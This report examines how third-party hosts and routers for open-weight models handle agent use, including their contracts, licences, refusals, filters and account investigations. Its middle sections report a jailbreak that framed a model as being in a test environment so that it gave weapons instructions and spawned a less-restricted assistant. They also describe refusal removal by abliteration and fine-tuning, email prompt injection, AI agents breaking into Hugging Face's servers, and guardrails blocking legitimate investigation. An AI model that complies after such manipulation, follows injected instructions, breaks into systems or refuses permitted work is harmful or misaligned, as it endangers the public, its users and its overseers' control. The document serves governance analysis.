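# Third-party hosts of open-weight AI models: do they oversee autonomous use?

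## What is a third-party host, and what could it control?

A third-party host of AI models is a company that runs models it did not train and sells access to them over the internet. The business exists because some developers (the organisations that train models) publish their models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Meta did this with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen, and the Chinese company DeepSeek with its models of the same name. Anyone can download these open-weight models and, with enough hardware, run or modify them, and the developer has no practical way to recall them.

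OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their closed models, GPT and Claude, to themselves, so customers can reach those models only through the developer or a partner it has authorised. The developer can monitor for abuse and close accounts. When another company serves an open-weight model, the developer is not involved, and any monitoring falls to the company that runs the machines, if it falls to anyone.

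This matters a good deal for agents, which are programs in which a model chooses one action after another and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. Some people let an agent take dozens of steps with little or no human approval, which this report calls "autonomous use". Hosts may restrain such use, or they may only make it easy to buy without the developer's safeguards. Which they do depends first on what they can see and stop.

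### Why people pay to run a free model

Raphaelson (2026), in *What's an inference provider?*, divides a model's life into training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Every answer takes computing time, so running a model costs money even if its weights are free. Somebody has to pay for GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), install serving software and keep the system running. A host does that work and lets customers send requests through an API, an interface between programs.

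Customers use third-party hosts partly because an open-weight model can do high-volume, simple work, such as summarising or sorting documents, for a fraction of what the best closed models cost. Hosts also tune their hardware for speed, and a product that can call several suppliers keeps working if one of them has an outage. Hosts have attracted investors too. Raphaelson reported in April 2026 that Together AI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $7.5 billion, and that Fireworks AI had raised at $4 billion the year before.

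His list does not include escaping a developer's rules. He was writing for people who build ordinary products, so the omission proves little about anyone who does want to escape those rules. Still, a host's typical customer probably wants something ordinary, such as a cheaper way to summarize text.

### Five ways to run the same model

People use "host" loosely for several businesses, and the differences decide who can see what.

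| Type | Examples | What it handles | What reaches it from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist host | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Runs the model on hardware it controls | The full text of every request and reply |
| Router | OpenRouter, Martian | Takes payment, picks a host, passes requests and replies along | The same text, in transit |
| Cloud marketplace | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | Offers models beside the customer's other cloud services | The full text, and sometimes the systems the agent acts on |
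| GPU rental firm | CoreWeave, Lambda | Rents out machines on which the customer installs a model | Billing data and hardware load, normally no text |
| Self-hosting on owned hardware | None | The customer does everything | Nothing reaches an outside company |

Hosts and routers are easy to confuse because they sell what looks like the same API. Fireworks AI's blog post *Inference Providers vs. API Routers* distinguishes them by whether one company controls both the address that receives a request and the hardware that processes it. A host controls both, though it may hold the hardware under a long-term agreement with another company. A router has no such hardware and depends on whichever host it forwards to. According to the post, "a router can only bind itself", so a router's promise to delete a customer's data does not commit the host that processes the data. Fireworks AI competes with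 routers for customers and has an interest in making them look risky, but the router OpenRouter agrees on this point. It says in its documentation that each company it forwards requests to has its own policy on logging and retention.

A cloud marketplace can be unusually close to an agent's work because its selling point is that the model runs next to the customer's other systems. The same company may serve the model and store the database that the agent is editing, though it may never connect the two.

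Renting GPUs counts as self-hosting, because the customer runs the model, not the GPU provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on providers' privacy policies and conversations with the firms, found that providers already collect names, payment details, the hardware each customer ordered and the hours of use, and often also power draw and network traffic. From such data, a provider can probably tell training from large-scale inference. In one research dataset, classifiers told AI workloads of ten different designs apart with 95% accuracy, although Heim and colleagues doubt that data from real data centres would be as clean. By design, the provider typically cannot inspect the customer's code and data, so it may know that a model is running but not which model or what it has been asked to do.

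A single request may involve several of these types. For example, a customer may use an app that calls a router, which calls a host that rents its GPUs, with a separate contract at each step.

### One step of an agent's work

A hypothetical accounting firm has four employees and a full shared drive. One employee installs an agent program on an office computer, connects the program to the drive and types, "Free up some space, and don't keep asking me about it." The program uses an open-weight model through a router.

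The program first sends a request containing the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the details the model must fill in. For example, one tool might list files and another might delete a folder. OpenRouter's *Tool & Function Calling* requires the program to include this list in every request that uses tools, so that the router can check the list's format.

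By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router then picks a host at random, favouring those that score well on price, speed, the wait before a reply starts, spare capacity, failure rate and whether their tool requests come back well formed. None of these criteria concerns safeguards. Later requests in the same conversation go to the same host while it still has the earlier text ready for reuse. If a request fails, the router picks again from the remaining hosts.

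Customers can also make this choice themselves instead of leaving it to the router. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, documentation for an agent program, shows how to attach preferences to an agent's requests. One of its examples excludes Together AI and another host for data privacy. An agent's owner can therefore avoid a host by adding a line or two of settings.

The host then runs the model, which returns either ordinary text or a tool request. A tool request is a short structured message that names a tool and its details, such as one to delete the folder "Archive 2019". The program on the office computer receives the message and deletes the folder, using whatever login the employee gave it. OpenRouter's description is that "The LLM does not call the tools directly" (an LLM is a large language model). The program then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation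 back for the next step. *Function calling*, documentation from another company, Modular, describes the same process, with the earlier messages sent again alongside the new result.

OpenRouter publishes a sample program that repeats this cycle for up to ten rounds and runs any tool the model calls, without a person's approval. That is sensible in the sample, where the only tool searches a library catalogue. But the customer's own code sets the limit and determines whether approval is required, so the host would have no direct way to know if someone removed the limit or added an approval step.

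OpenRouter's "server tools" are an exception to the rule that actions happen on the customer's side. These tools call outside services such as search engines and sandboxes (isolated computers for running code), so the companies in the chain are more directly involved in the action.

### What each party sees

The program resends the conversation each time it calls the model, so a host that takes over at step thirty also receives steps one to twenty-nine, unless the program has shortened them. The host therefore has the employee's instruction, the list of tools, each request the model made and each result that came back.

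The host learns of a deletion only through text the customer's program sends to report it. If the agent stops after its last action, the host doesn't receive a report of that action. The tool list shows that the agent can delete folders, but it may not show whether the login covers one folder or every client's tax records, or whether the firm keeps a backup. The same text could therefore describe a routine cleanup or a deletion that ends the business.

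A router handles the same text as the hosts, and it can follow an agent that moves from one host to another. OpenRouter already checks tool requests automatically and at scale, to score hosts on how often the requests come back in the right form. The check it documents concerns form, so a correctly formed request to delete the wrong folder would pass. By default, OpenRouter keeps mostly metadata, such as the length of a request and the time it took, though there are exceptions.

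The company that runs the shared drive sees the deletion and the login behind it, but perhaps no sign that an AI model was involved. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how outsiders might keep track of agents, treats such tool and service providers as a separate place to apply pressure. A bank, for example, could turn away agents that carry no trusted identifier. This would affect even agents that people run entirely on their own hardware. As the paper notes, however, an agent can avoid the check by skipping the official interface and clicking through the website as a person would.

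The paper also assumed that whoever serves an agent can see its inputs and outputs, and it noted that the companies serving agents at the time also developed them. When a third party hosts the model, the developer, who might know how it misbehaves, cannot see the inputs and outputs. The host can see them, but it did not train the model and may know little about how it misbehaves.

### Malicious use and careless delegation

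The accounting firm delegated carelessly. It meant no harm, but it gave an agent more access and freedom than was prudent. An example of malicious use would be a fraudster who tells an agent to write to pensioners in their bank's name, answer their questions and record any card numbers they send.

The two cases look very different to a host. The fraudster's purpose shows in the conversation because he has to ask the model for the messages, even if he calls them a training exercise. A host can prohibit such requests and filter for them, and hosts' rules do mostly address this kind of conduct. The employee at the accounting firm has asked for nothing illegal or even unusual. The harm comes from giving the agent more freedom than it should have had, and that happens mostly on the customer's side.

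A host could notice signs that an agent is poorly supervised, such as an unrestricted command line in the tool list, an instruction never to ask for confirmation, or three hundred steps without human input. But a competent engineer testing software on a disposable machine produces the same pattern, so a host that blocked it would probably annoy many careful customers for each careless one it caught. The host could more easily recognize a tool request that is harmful on its face, such as one to break into someone else's server, whatever the user intended.

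*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that a monitor could pause a consequential action until the user confirms it, much as banks hold a suspicious payment. This addresses carelessness better than a ban does. A host could pause the action by withholding the tool request. Reaching the user is harder, because the host's only live connection is to the program, and the employee set the program not to ask for confirmation.

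Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, similarly distinguishes "misuse", which is intentional, from "reckless use", which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. It recommends that product-safety policies also address reckless use, and suggests that misuse may call for wider public-safety measures. But the example it works through, non-consensual intimate imagery, involves only misuse and doesn't cover reckless use such as giving an agent too many permissions.

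### The host as a control point

The idea that intermediary companies should do some of a regulator's work is old. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and banks keep records and look for laundered money. Heim and colleagues applied the idea to compute providers, the firms that supply computing power for AI, and gave them four roles. Providers would be securers, who protect models and data from theft; record keepers, who retain information about customers and their usage; verifiers, who check who customers are and what kind of work they run; and enforcers, who limit or deny access to those who break the rules.

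That proposal concerns providers whose customers build or run the most advanced AI at enormous scale. A footnote excludes services that offer ready-made models, as hosts do, but adds that the same roles could help if someone wanted to regulate those too. Securing the weights is pointless when anyone can download them, so a host's security role is limited to protecting customers' data and account keys. A host is better placed than a compute provider to act against a particular model. Heim and colleagues judged that compute providers could not yet do this without looking into customers' code or data, whereas a host knows which model it is running, because it installed it, and can stop offering it.

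Checking who is behind large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, is harder for a host than checking a few large clients before a training run that lasts for months. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) thinks the argument about intermediaries "transfers cleanly to inference" but that nobody has worked out how it would operate there. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at inference and found that fifteen already have commercial technology in production. However, the evidence came from four vendors, and the favourable ratings assume that the company serving the model cooperates.

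Partnership on AI's map of the supply chain covers the same duties across four kinds of actor: those who provide a model, those who adapt it, hosting services, and those who build applications. It divides fifteen measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm among them. Hosting services here include sites that only offer weights for download, which may be why they come second in line for monitoring misuse. The explanation underneath is firmer, stating that a service running the model online should monitor usage directly and enforce its terms. The document also warns that some responsibilities may go unmet in such a long chain. This could happen if the host and the application's builder each assume that the other has a filter.

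Whether a company in the chain is a real control point depends on whether it can identify users, observe use, block requests and cut off access. In principle, a host can do all four in some form. Later sections compare each of these powers with what hosts actually do.

A host can identify the account that pays, but the person typing may be someone else. For example, the search company DuckDuckGo runs a chat service, Duck.ai, that removes users' IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) before passing their prompts to Together AI and others. This is good for privacy, but it means the host sees a great many users as a single customer.

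A host can observe the text sent to a model because it has to pass through the host's machines for the model to answer it. As *Visibility into AI Agents* points out, a filter can check a request as it goes by without anyone keeping a log, though a host that keeps no records will struggle to reconstruct an incident afterwards.

The main difference between a host and a company that only rents out GPUs is that a host can refuse a request before the model runs or withhold the model's reply. The agent program usually waits for a tool request in that reply before it acts, so if the host withholds the request, the folder stays where it is.

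Cutting off an account is technically trivial, and Heim and colleagues rate it highly feasible even for landlords. But on its own it achieves the least when the model is open-weight, because the customer can still use the model elsewhere. Partnership on AI found it unclear how much people prefer cloud versions of open models to running them locally, which requires hardware and expertise. The strength of that preference limits how much even a diligent host can control.

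## What do hosts' terms forbid, and do they cover autonomous agents?

A host needs grounds to block requests or close accounts, and those grounds are in the contract that each customer accepts, usually by opening an account. The contract normally includes an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. This policy may be a separate document or a few clauses in the general terms.

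*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an early study of developers' policies from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published what they permit, restrict and prohibit. Only three disclosed how they enforce these rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. The developers chose which uses to forbid. Unlike a model card, which describes a model and may list unsuitable uses, an acceptable use policy is legally binding because it is part of the terms of service or the model's licence.

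When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the developer's terms of service do not apply to its users, though any rules in the model's licence still do. Any other restrictions have to come from the host's contract, or from the router's if there is one.

### What the contracts name

Together AI's terms of service, updated on May 19, 2026, forbid customers from using the service to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic, harmful to minors or otherwise unlawful, or that amounts to a crime or encourages one. This wording would suit a messaging company, as would a disclaimer that rejects liability for communications customers send or fail to send. It isn't obvious that the ban covers an agent that deletes files or buys shares, although a separate clause forbids any use that breaks the law. The terms don't mention weapons or AI agents.

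OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, last updated on August 31, 2026, has a longer list, though it also leaves out weapons. It forbids use for illegal purposes, violating other people's rights, fraud, impersonation, and uploading malware or child sexual abuse material. Customers also may not try to break a model's safeguards unless OpenRouter has approved the attempt as research.

OpenRouter also seems to have a separate acceptable use policy. Zed's *Acceptable Use Policies*, a March 2026 page from the maker of a code editor, lists OpenRouter among the services that have one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises the policy as forbidding, among other things, content that involves weapons of mass destruction, unlawful surveillance or systematic deception. But ConductAtlas says it did not have the exact text of the weapons clause and that the real categories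 may differ, so its account of that clause is weak evidence.

Large customers can instead sign OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (June 22, 2026), which has fewer restrictions. These do not mention fraud, malware or attempts to break a model's safeguards. They still cover illegal use, unlawful content and violations of others' rights, and OpenRouter may terminate the agreement immediately over any of these.

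ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy* quotes Fireworks AI's main clause as it stood in spring 2026. Customers may not use the service in a way that is illegal, fraudulent, false, deceptive or defamatory, or that promotes hatred, violence or harm. They also may not use it in any way that Fireworks, in its sole discretion, considers potentially harmful or objectionable. ConductAtlas found similar provisions on 286 of the 352 platforms it follows, and its comparisons include TikTok and Tinder. The clause is therefore fairly ordinary internet boilerplate, and a customer can learn little from it about AI in particular.

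DeepInfra's *Terms of Service*, dated October 15, 2026, are more specific than Together AI's, though DeepInfra is the cheaper host. They forbid illegal, fraudulent and deceptive use, malware, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and unapproved probing of networks. They also forbid "high-risk" uses, in which a failure of the service could kill someone, and they mention weapons only there, alongside nuclear facilities and life-support devices. That rule bars a customer from running a missile system on DeepInfra, but it doesn't cover asking a model how to build a bomb, because the danger in that case doesn't come from the service failing. Only the general ban on illegal use would apply to that request.

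| Matter | Together AI | OpenRouter, general terms | Fireworks AI, main clause | DeepInfra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Weapons | Not named | Not named | Not named, though promoting violence is | Weapons systems, as a high-risk use |
| Cyber operations | Attacks on Together AI's own service | Interference with the service and networks connected to it | Not named | Attacks on the service, and probing it or "any connected network" |
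| Malware | Introducing it through the API or to the service | Uploading or spreading it | Not named | Storing or transmitting it |
| High-risk decisions | Not named | Customer decides whether a model is suitable | Not named | Forbidden where failure could kill, injure or do severe physical or environmental damage |
| AI agents | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Human approval | Not named | Customer's responsibility | Not named | Not named |
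| Who answers for users | Customer, for all content and output | Customer, for its staff and its own customers | Organisation, for its staff and contractors | Customer, for everyone who uses its account |

Many of the more specific rules protect the host. Together AI forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking or to build a competing product, and ConductAtlas describes a similar restriction at Fireworks. Together AI's malware clause covers malicious code introduced through the API or to the service. A customer who asks a model to write ransomware for use elsewhere may send only a paragraph of English, so it is arguable whether the clause applies, though the general ban on criminal conduct probably does.

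More precise rules are not hard to write. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a cloud company's API service, forbids phishing, deceptive messages at scale, disinformation, tools for breaking into systems without authorisation, and "autonomous cyberweapons". The word "autonomous" is rare in such policies, and here it describes something already malicious.

### Agents and human approval

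OpenRouter's and DeepInfra's terms use the word "agents" in the legal sense of people or firms that act on a company's behalf. OpenRouter's terms also mention scripts and robots, in a rule against scraping its own site. Neither company limits how many steps a program may take or which tools a customer may connect to a model.

OpenRouter's disclaimers come closest to a rule on supervision. They make customers "solely responsible for evaluating outputs, implementing appropriate human review and safeguards". But OpenRouter does not define "appropriate" or require approval before an agent acts. The phrase is in the section that limits what OpenRouter owes its customers, and the list of prohibited conduct does not include running an agent without review. OpenRouter could cite the phrase in a dispute over who should pay for an accident, but it would have a harder time using it to show that a customer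 had broken a rule before anything went wrong.

DeepInfra's customers may not "intentionally or negligently" interfere with the service or with systems and networks connected to it. If an agent gets stuck and sends the same request thousands of times an hour, its owner might well breach this clause without meaning any harm. Together AI similarly forbids customers to put an unreasonable load on its API. A runaway agent can therefore break a host's rules by disrupting or overloading the host's service, but not by deleting everything on its owner's shared drive.

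Fireworks' discretionary clause could in theory apply to that agent too, since deleting a shared drive harms the people who use it. But the clause doesn't indicate how much supervision Fireworks expects from the customer, and Fireworks could only enforce it after noticing the problem.

Hosts have reasonable grounds for not requiring human approval in these contracts, since they couldn't check compliance and a blanket requirement would put many careful customers in breach. A narrower term might still help, such as one asking customers to require confirmation before an agent deletes data or spends money. Hosts couldn't verify that either, but it would have given the employee at the accounting firm some warning if they had read the terms, which seems unlikely.

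### Who answers for the customer's users

Many customers build products on a hosted model and sell them to other people, and hosts' contracts make these customers responsible for how the products are used. OpenRouter requires them to make their own customers follow the rules and holds them solely responsible for breaches of a model's terms. Under DeepInfra's contract, a customer is liable for all use of its account, "whether or not authorized", as if the customer had done it. According to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the terms of July 10, 2026, a company is responsible for its employees' and contractors' actions, even those it did not know about.

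Judging by their wording, these clauses were not written with AI agents in mind, but they strongly favor hosts when an agent misbehaves. DeepInfra does not have to determine whether the customer intended the agent's actions, because the customer is responsible for any use through their account. The customer must also defend DeepInfra against third-party claims, unless a claim results exclusively from DeepInfra's gross negligence.

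If the customer suffers the loss, it can recover little from the host. OpenRouter limits its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. DeepInfra limits its liability to six months of payments. A small business could spend $20 on an agent that destroys records worth far more than it can recover. These contract terms also give a host little financial reason to look for careless customers.

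### Rules that come with the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights normally attaches a licence, and some licences come with a list of forbidden uses. Cohere's policy for its research models, for example, says users may not use them for violence or harassment, among other things, or "allow others" to do so. The policy also covers modified versions of the models, and its wording could bind a company that serves such a model as well as the person who types the prompt. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 has much more detailed prohibitions than most hosts' terms, including a ban on fake reviews, and provides an email address for reporting violations.

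Other developers choose a standard software licence that does not restrict how the model is used. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice and the licence with it. The licence contains no list of forbidden uses for a host to pass on.

Hosts connect these licences to their own contracts in different ways. Together AI tells customers to comply with the terms of whichever model they use, and adds that the model's terms prevail in a conflict. A permissive licence probably does not cancel Together AI's own restrictions. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's model, for example, does not mention obscene material, so it does not conflict with Together AI's ban on it. The licence also gives people permission to use the weights, not Together AI's computers. Still, the clause is loose enough that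 a determined customer could argue otherwise.

DeepInfra's terms are also unclear about which rules apply to open-source models. Under the terms, third-party licences "exclusively" govern the use of third-party content, which includes these models. But DeepInfra's own restrictions apply to use of its service, which includes running a model there. Presumably both the licences and DeepInfra's restrictions apply.

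OpenRouter distinguishes more clearly between its own terms, which govern the customer's relationship with OpenRouter, and each model's terms, which govern use of that model. OpenRouter's prohibitions therefore still apply when a model has a permissive licence. Customers accept a model's terms by using it and accept any later changes by continuing to use it. OpenRouter links to the models' terms but warns that some may be missing or wrong, and it leaves customers to check for themselves.

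OpenRouter forbids content that breaks the terms of either the model or the provider running it, so a customer may have to follow OpenRouter's terms, the host's terms and the developer's licence. If OpenRouter switches hosts after a failed request, the rules that apply to an agent could change partway through a job without the customer noticing.

GMI Cloud, another company that sells access to AI models, assumes that a client has reviewed and accepted the terms of every model it uses. It disclaims errors in those terms in almost the same words as OpenRouter, which suggests that one company borrowed from the other or that both used a common template. Together AI promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not those that arise because the customer broke a model's terms.

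### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Closed models largely avoid this complicated mix of terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in the version effective October 29, 2025, forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. They also forbid harassment, terrorism, non-consensual intimate content and illicit goods. The weapons ban is far more explicit than anything on weapons in the four contracts above.

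However, these rules apply only to OpenAI's "services". Together AI offers gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Someone who runs that model through Together AI is not using OpenAI's services, so OpenAI's weapons clause does not cover them.

OpenAI's 2025 policies also forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas such as credit, employment and medicine without human review. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law, health care and finance before it reaches consumers. These rules come closer to restraining autonomous use than anything in the hosts' contracts, because they can apply to a customer who means well. But they cover only certain uses, and tidying an office's shared drive is not one of them. The accounting firm that lost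 its files would probably have complied with both policies.

A detailed policy is also no proof of enforcement, which few of the developers in Stanford CRFM's survey explained.

### Four agents under these terms

Four hypothetical customers each connect an agent to a hosted model. Each model has an MIT licence, so the only restrictions on use come from the host or router.

**Bulk fake reviews.** Suppose a restaurant owner has an agent write three hundred reviews under invented names and post them over a month. OpenRouter forbids fraudulent activity and false claims of affiliation (section 7), Fireworks forbids false or deceptive use, and DeepInfra forbids deceptive purposes (section 11(a)). Together AI has no clause on fraud or deception, so it would have to rely on its bans on unlawful material and unlawful use (sections 4.2 and 4.3). Those should be enough in the United States, where a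 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule prohibits fake reviews. If the agent ran on Llama 3, Meta's policy would also apply, and it explicitly bans fake reviews.

**Unauthorised network scanning.** A student might use an agent to look for security weaknesses in a hospital's computers without the hospital's permission. The clauses that sound most relevant are narrow. Together AI forbids customers to probe or scan "the Services", meaning Together AI's own services (section 4.3). OpenRouter forbids disrupting networks connected to its service or used to provide it (section 7), but a scan may not disrupt anything.

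DeepInfra's terms come closest to covering this case. Section 11(a) bans probing "any connected network" without DeepInfra's written consent. But probing the hospital's network should require the hospital's consent, so DeepInfra probably meant only networks connected to its own systems.

The general bans on illegal use clearly apply if the agent breaks in. It is harder to say whether they cover a scan without a break-in, because laws differ and some countries may not make it a crime. OpenRouter could also argue that the student violated the hospital's rights. A professional tester with the hospital's permission would send much the same requests, so the host couldn't tell a breach from ordinary work without knowing about the permission.

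**An unattended trading bot.** Suppose a man lets an agent trade his savings overnight through his brokerage account. This is lawful in itself. OpenRouter's terms don't forbid it, and they leave him to decide whether the model suits a "regulated, high-risk" use (section 5.6). DeepInfra's high-risk clause covers death, injury and severe physical or environmental damage, so it doesn't apply to a bot that can only lose him money. Fireworks could object only by calling the bot harmful or objectionable.

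Yet he does breach Together AI's terms. Section 4.1 forbids customers from sending the company "any financial or medical information of any nature", and a trading bot can hardly work without sending balances and prices. The rule applies whether or not the bot acts autonomously. He would also breach it if he approved every trade himself, and so would an analyst who asked for a summary of an annual report. The clause looks like a way for Together AI to avoid handling sensitive data, and the company would lose many ordinary customers if it enforced the clause literally.

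The bot might also break the law without being told to. If it repeatedly places large orders and cancels them before they are filled, regulators may treat this as market manipulation, depending on the circumstances. The bans on illegal use could then apply to a user who didn't know what the bot was doing.

**Full access to an email account.** A woman connects an agent to her mailbox and lets it read, send and delete messages without asking. Together AI's section 4.1 applies again here, because it also covers sensitive personal data such as passport and bank account numbers, and most mailboxes contain some. She breaches the terms when the agent opens a message containing such data and sends its contents to the model, and she can't easily know in advance which messages do.

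OpenRouter's terms require customers to promise that they own whatever they send or have the necessary permissions, and that sending it violates nobody's privacy (section 6.6). DeepInfra's terms require similar promises (section 7(c)). Read strictly, these clauses could cause problems for almost any email assistant, even one that only drafts replies for its owner to check, because mailboxes contain messages written by other people.

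None of the four contracts addresses the risk of letting the agent act. In an attack called "prompt injection", a stranger could send her an email with hidden instructions, such as to forward all her invoices to another address, and the model might follow them. OpenRouter's contract uses the term in its ban on customers who attack models without permission, but it has no rule about customers whose agents are exposed to such attacks.

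Section 10 of DeepInfra's terms makes customers responsible for keeping backups, so if an agent deletes something a customer needed, the customer clearly bears the loss.

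## Which safeguards and monitoring remain when a host serves the model?

A host can act on a breach of its rules only if it notices the breach. Developers of closed models have three kinds of safeguards against misuse. First, they train the model to refuse certain requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights and can prevent misuse even if nobody notices the attempt. Second, they check prompts and replies with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" or "weapons" and can block it. Third, their staff and software look for patterns in a customer's use over days or weeks, investigate what they find and ban people.

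A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals trained into the model but not the developer's classifiers or investigators, so it has to set up its own, pay for someone else's or do without.

### Refusals trained into the weights

Most open and closed models are trained to refuse some requests, as Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, explains in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A hosted model will therefore often refuse to provide a bomb recipe even if the host does nothing.

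These refusals are fairly easy to get around. In September 2026 Mindgard tested Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher interfered with the system instructions, the text that sets the rules for a conversation, and got the model to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents such as sarin. It still refused to plan a bombing, but it created a second assistant with fewer restrictions. This took a week. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and nobody else seems to have checked its account, but Garraghan's remark that jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's refusals) are now common isn't controversial.

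The attack used only text, so it would probably also work on a hosted copy of the model. A host's customers usually write the system instructions themselves, which makes the attack even easier.

Changing the weights is more thorough. "Abliteration" removes a model's tendency to refuse, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Customers can't abliterate a model copy that a host shares among all its customers. But Together AI also sells fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, and runs custom models that customers bring. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's guardrails, and concludes that controls outside the model can survive it. So whether a hosted model still refuses may depend on which of the host's products the customer buys. Some services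 advertise that their models refuse less.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for someone who runs the weights at home, but it seems too strong for a customer of a shared, unmodified model, who has to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards each time while the host could be watching.

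Refusals do little about careless delegation, however well they work. A request to tidy a shared drive contains nothing to refuse, and the developer could not have known during training which drives the model would have access to. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that developers mostly test and restrict a model before release, but other people later make it more capable by adding tools and surrounding software, in combinations that developers can't fully anticipate. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want rules for agents and cloud services to supplement rules for models.

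### Filters around each request

A classifier can still work after a user has persuaded the model to comply, because the classifier is a separate program and the same trick may not fool both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who spent several weeks and thousands of messages using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. The classifiers did not stop the researcher, but Anthropic estimates that they limited the help the researcher received to mostly clerical tasks.

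Filters work less well when the same request could serve good or bad ends. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, research that can lead to painkillers or to paralysing agents. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect a user's intent in such technical fields.

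Safeguards can also block legitimate work by mistake, so people can have good reasons to want a model with fewer filters. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because it looked like an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

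Hosts can use existing filters. Meta has published Llama Guard and Google has published ShieldGemma, two models that classify prompts and replies, and Nvidia offers a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails. OpenAI provides a free moderation service that customers can call before or after they call a model. Who decides whether the filter runs matters more than whether one is available. A fraudster can't turn off a filter that the host runs on all traffic, but if the host leaves the choice to customers, mostly those who were already careful will use it, such as a company building a homework helper for children.

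An optional filter probably wouldn't have saved the accounting firm's files either. The firm would have had to choose to add it, and these filters mostly screen for hateful, sexual or dangerous text rather than check whether someone still needs a folder.

### Investigating accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates accounts. Investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and sometimes share the findings with governments.

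A case in the September report shows what this adds to a filter. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so a company that relied only on filters would have stopped there. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

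The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It routed their traffic through the United States to hide their locations, and used a service that stored no prompts, to hide what they wrote. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and alerted other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

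Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in any of its five biological cases meant harm, and similar research on chikungunya could lead to better vaccines. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which makes its account hard to check. It also sells closed models, so it benefits if people think closed models are safer. Still, the investigators learned things that no single prompt contained, such as who the platform's customers were and what its software did after a refusal.

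Detecting other cases in the report depends even more on seeing many requests together. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European export controls, and each of his requests, for a quote or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, though any one of the conversations looked like harmless role-play.

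Investigations like these are not rare. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those it knew enough about to study in detail. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation.

### What Together AI and OpenRouter watch

Together AI's terms allow it to monitor how customers use its services, to check compliance and to improve the services (section 1.4). The terms do not describe any filter on prompts or replies, or how the company would investigate a suspicious account, though it may do more than they mention.

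Together AI customers can also turn on zero data retention by answering "No" in the privacy settings to storing prompts or using them for training (section 3.2). From then on, Together AI stores prompts and outputs only for as long as it needs to process each request. Section 3.2 makes no exception for suspected abuse.

Together AI can still collect "usage data", such as system logs and statistics on which models people use, for purposes that include monitoring for abuse (section 7.4). But this data excludes what customers write, and the company promises not to use it in a way that identifies them. Read literally, the clause would let Together AI learn that somebody is probably misusing a model but not use the data to find out who. The general right to monitor presumably allows it to look at individual accounts, though the terms don't explain how the two clauses relate.

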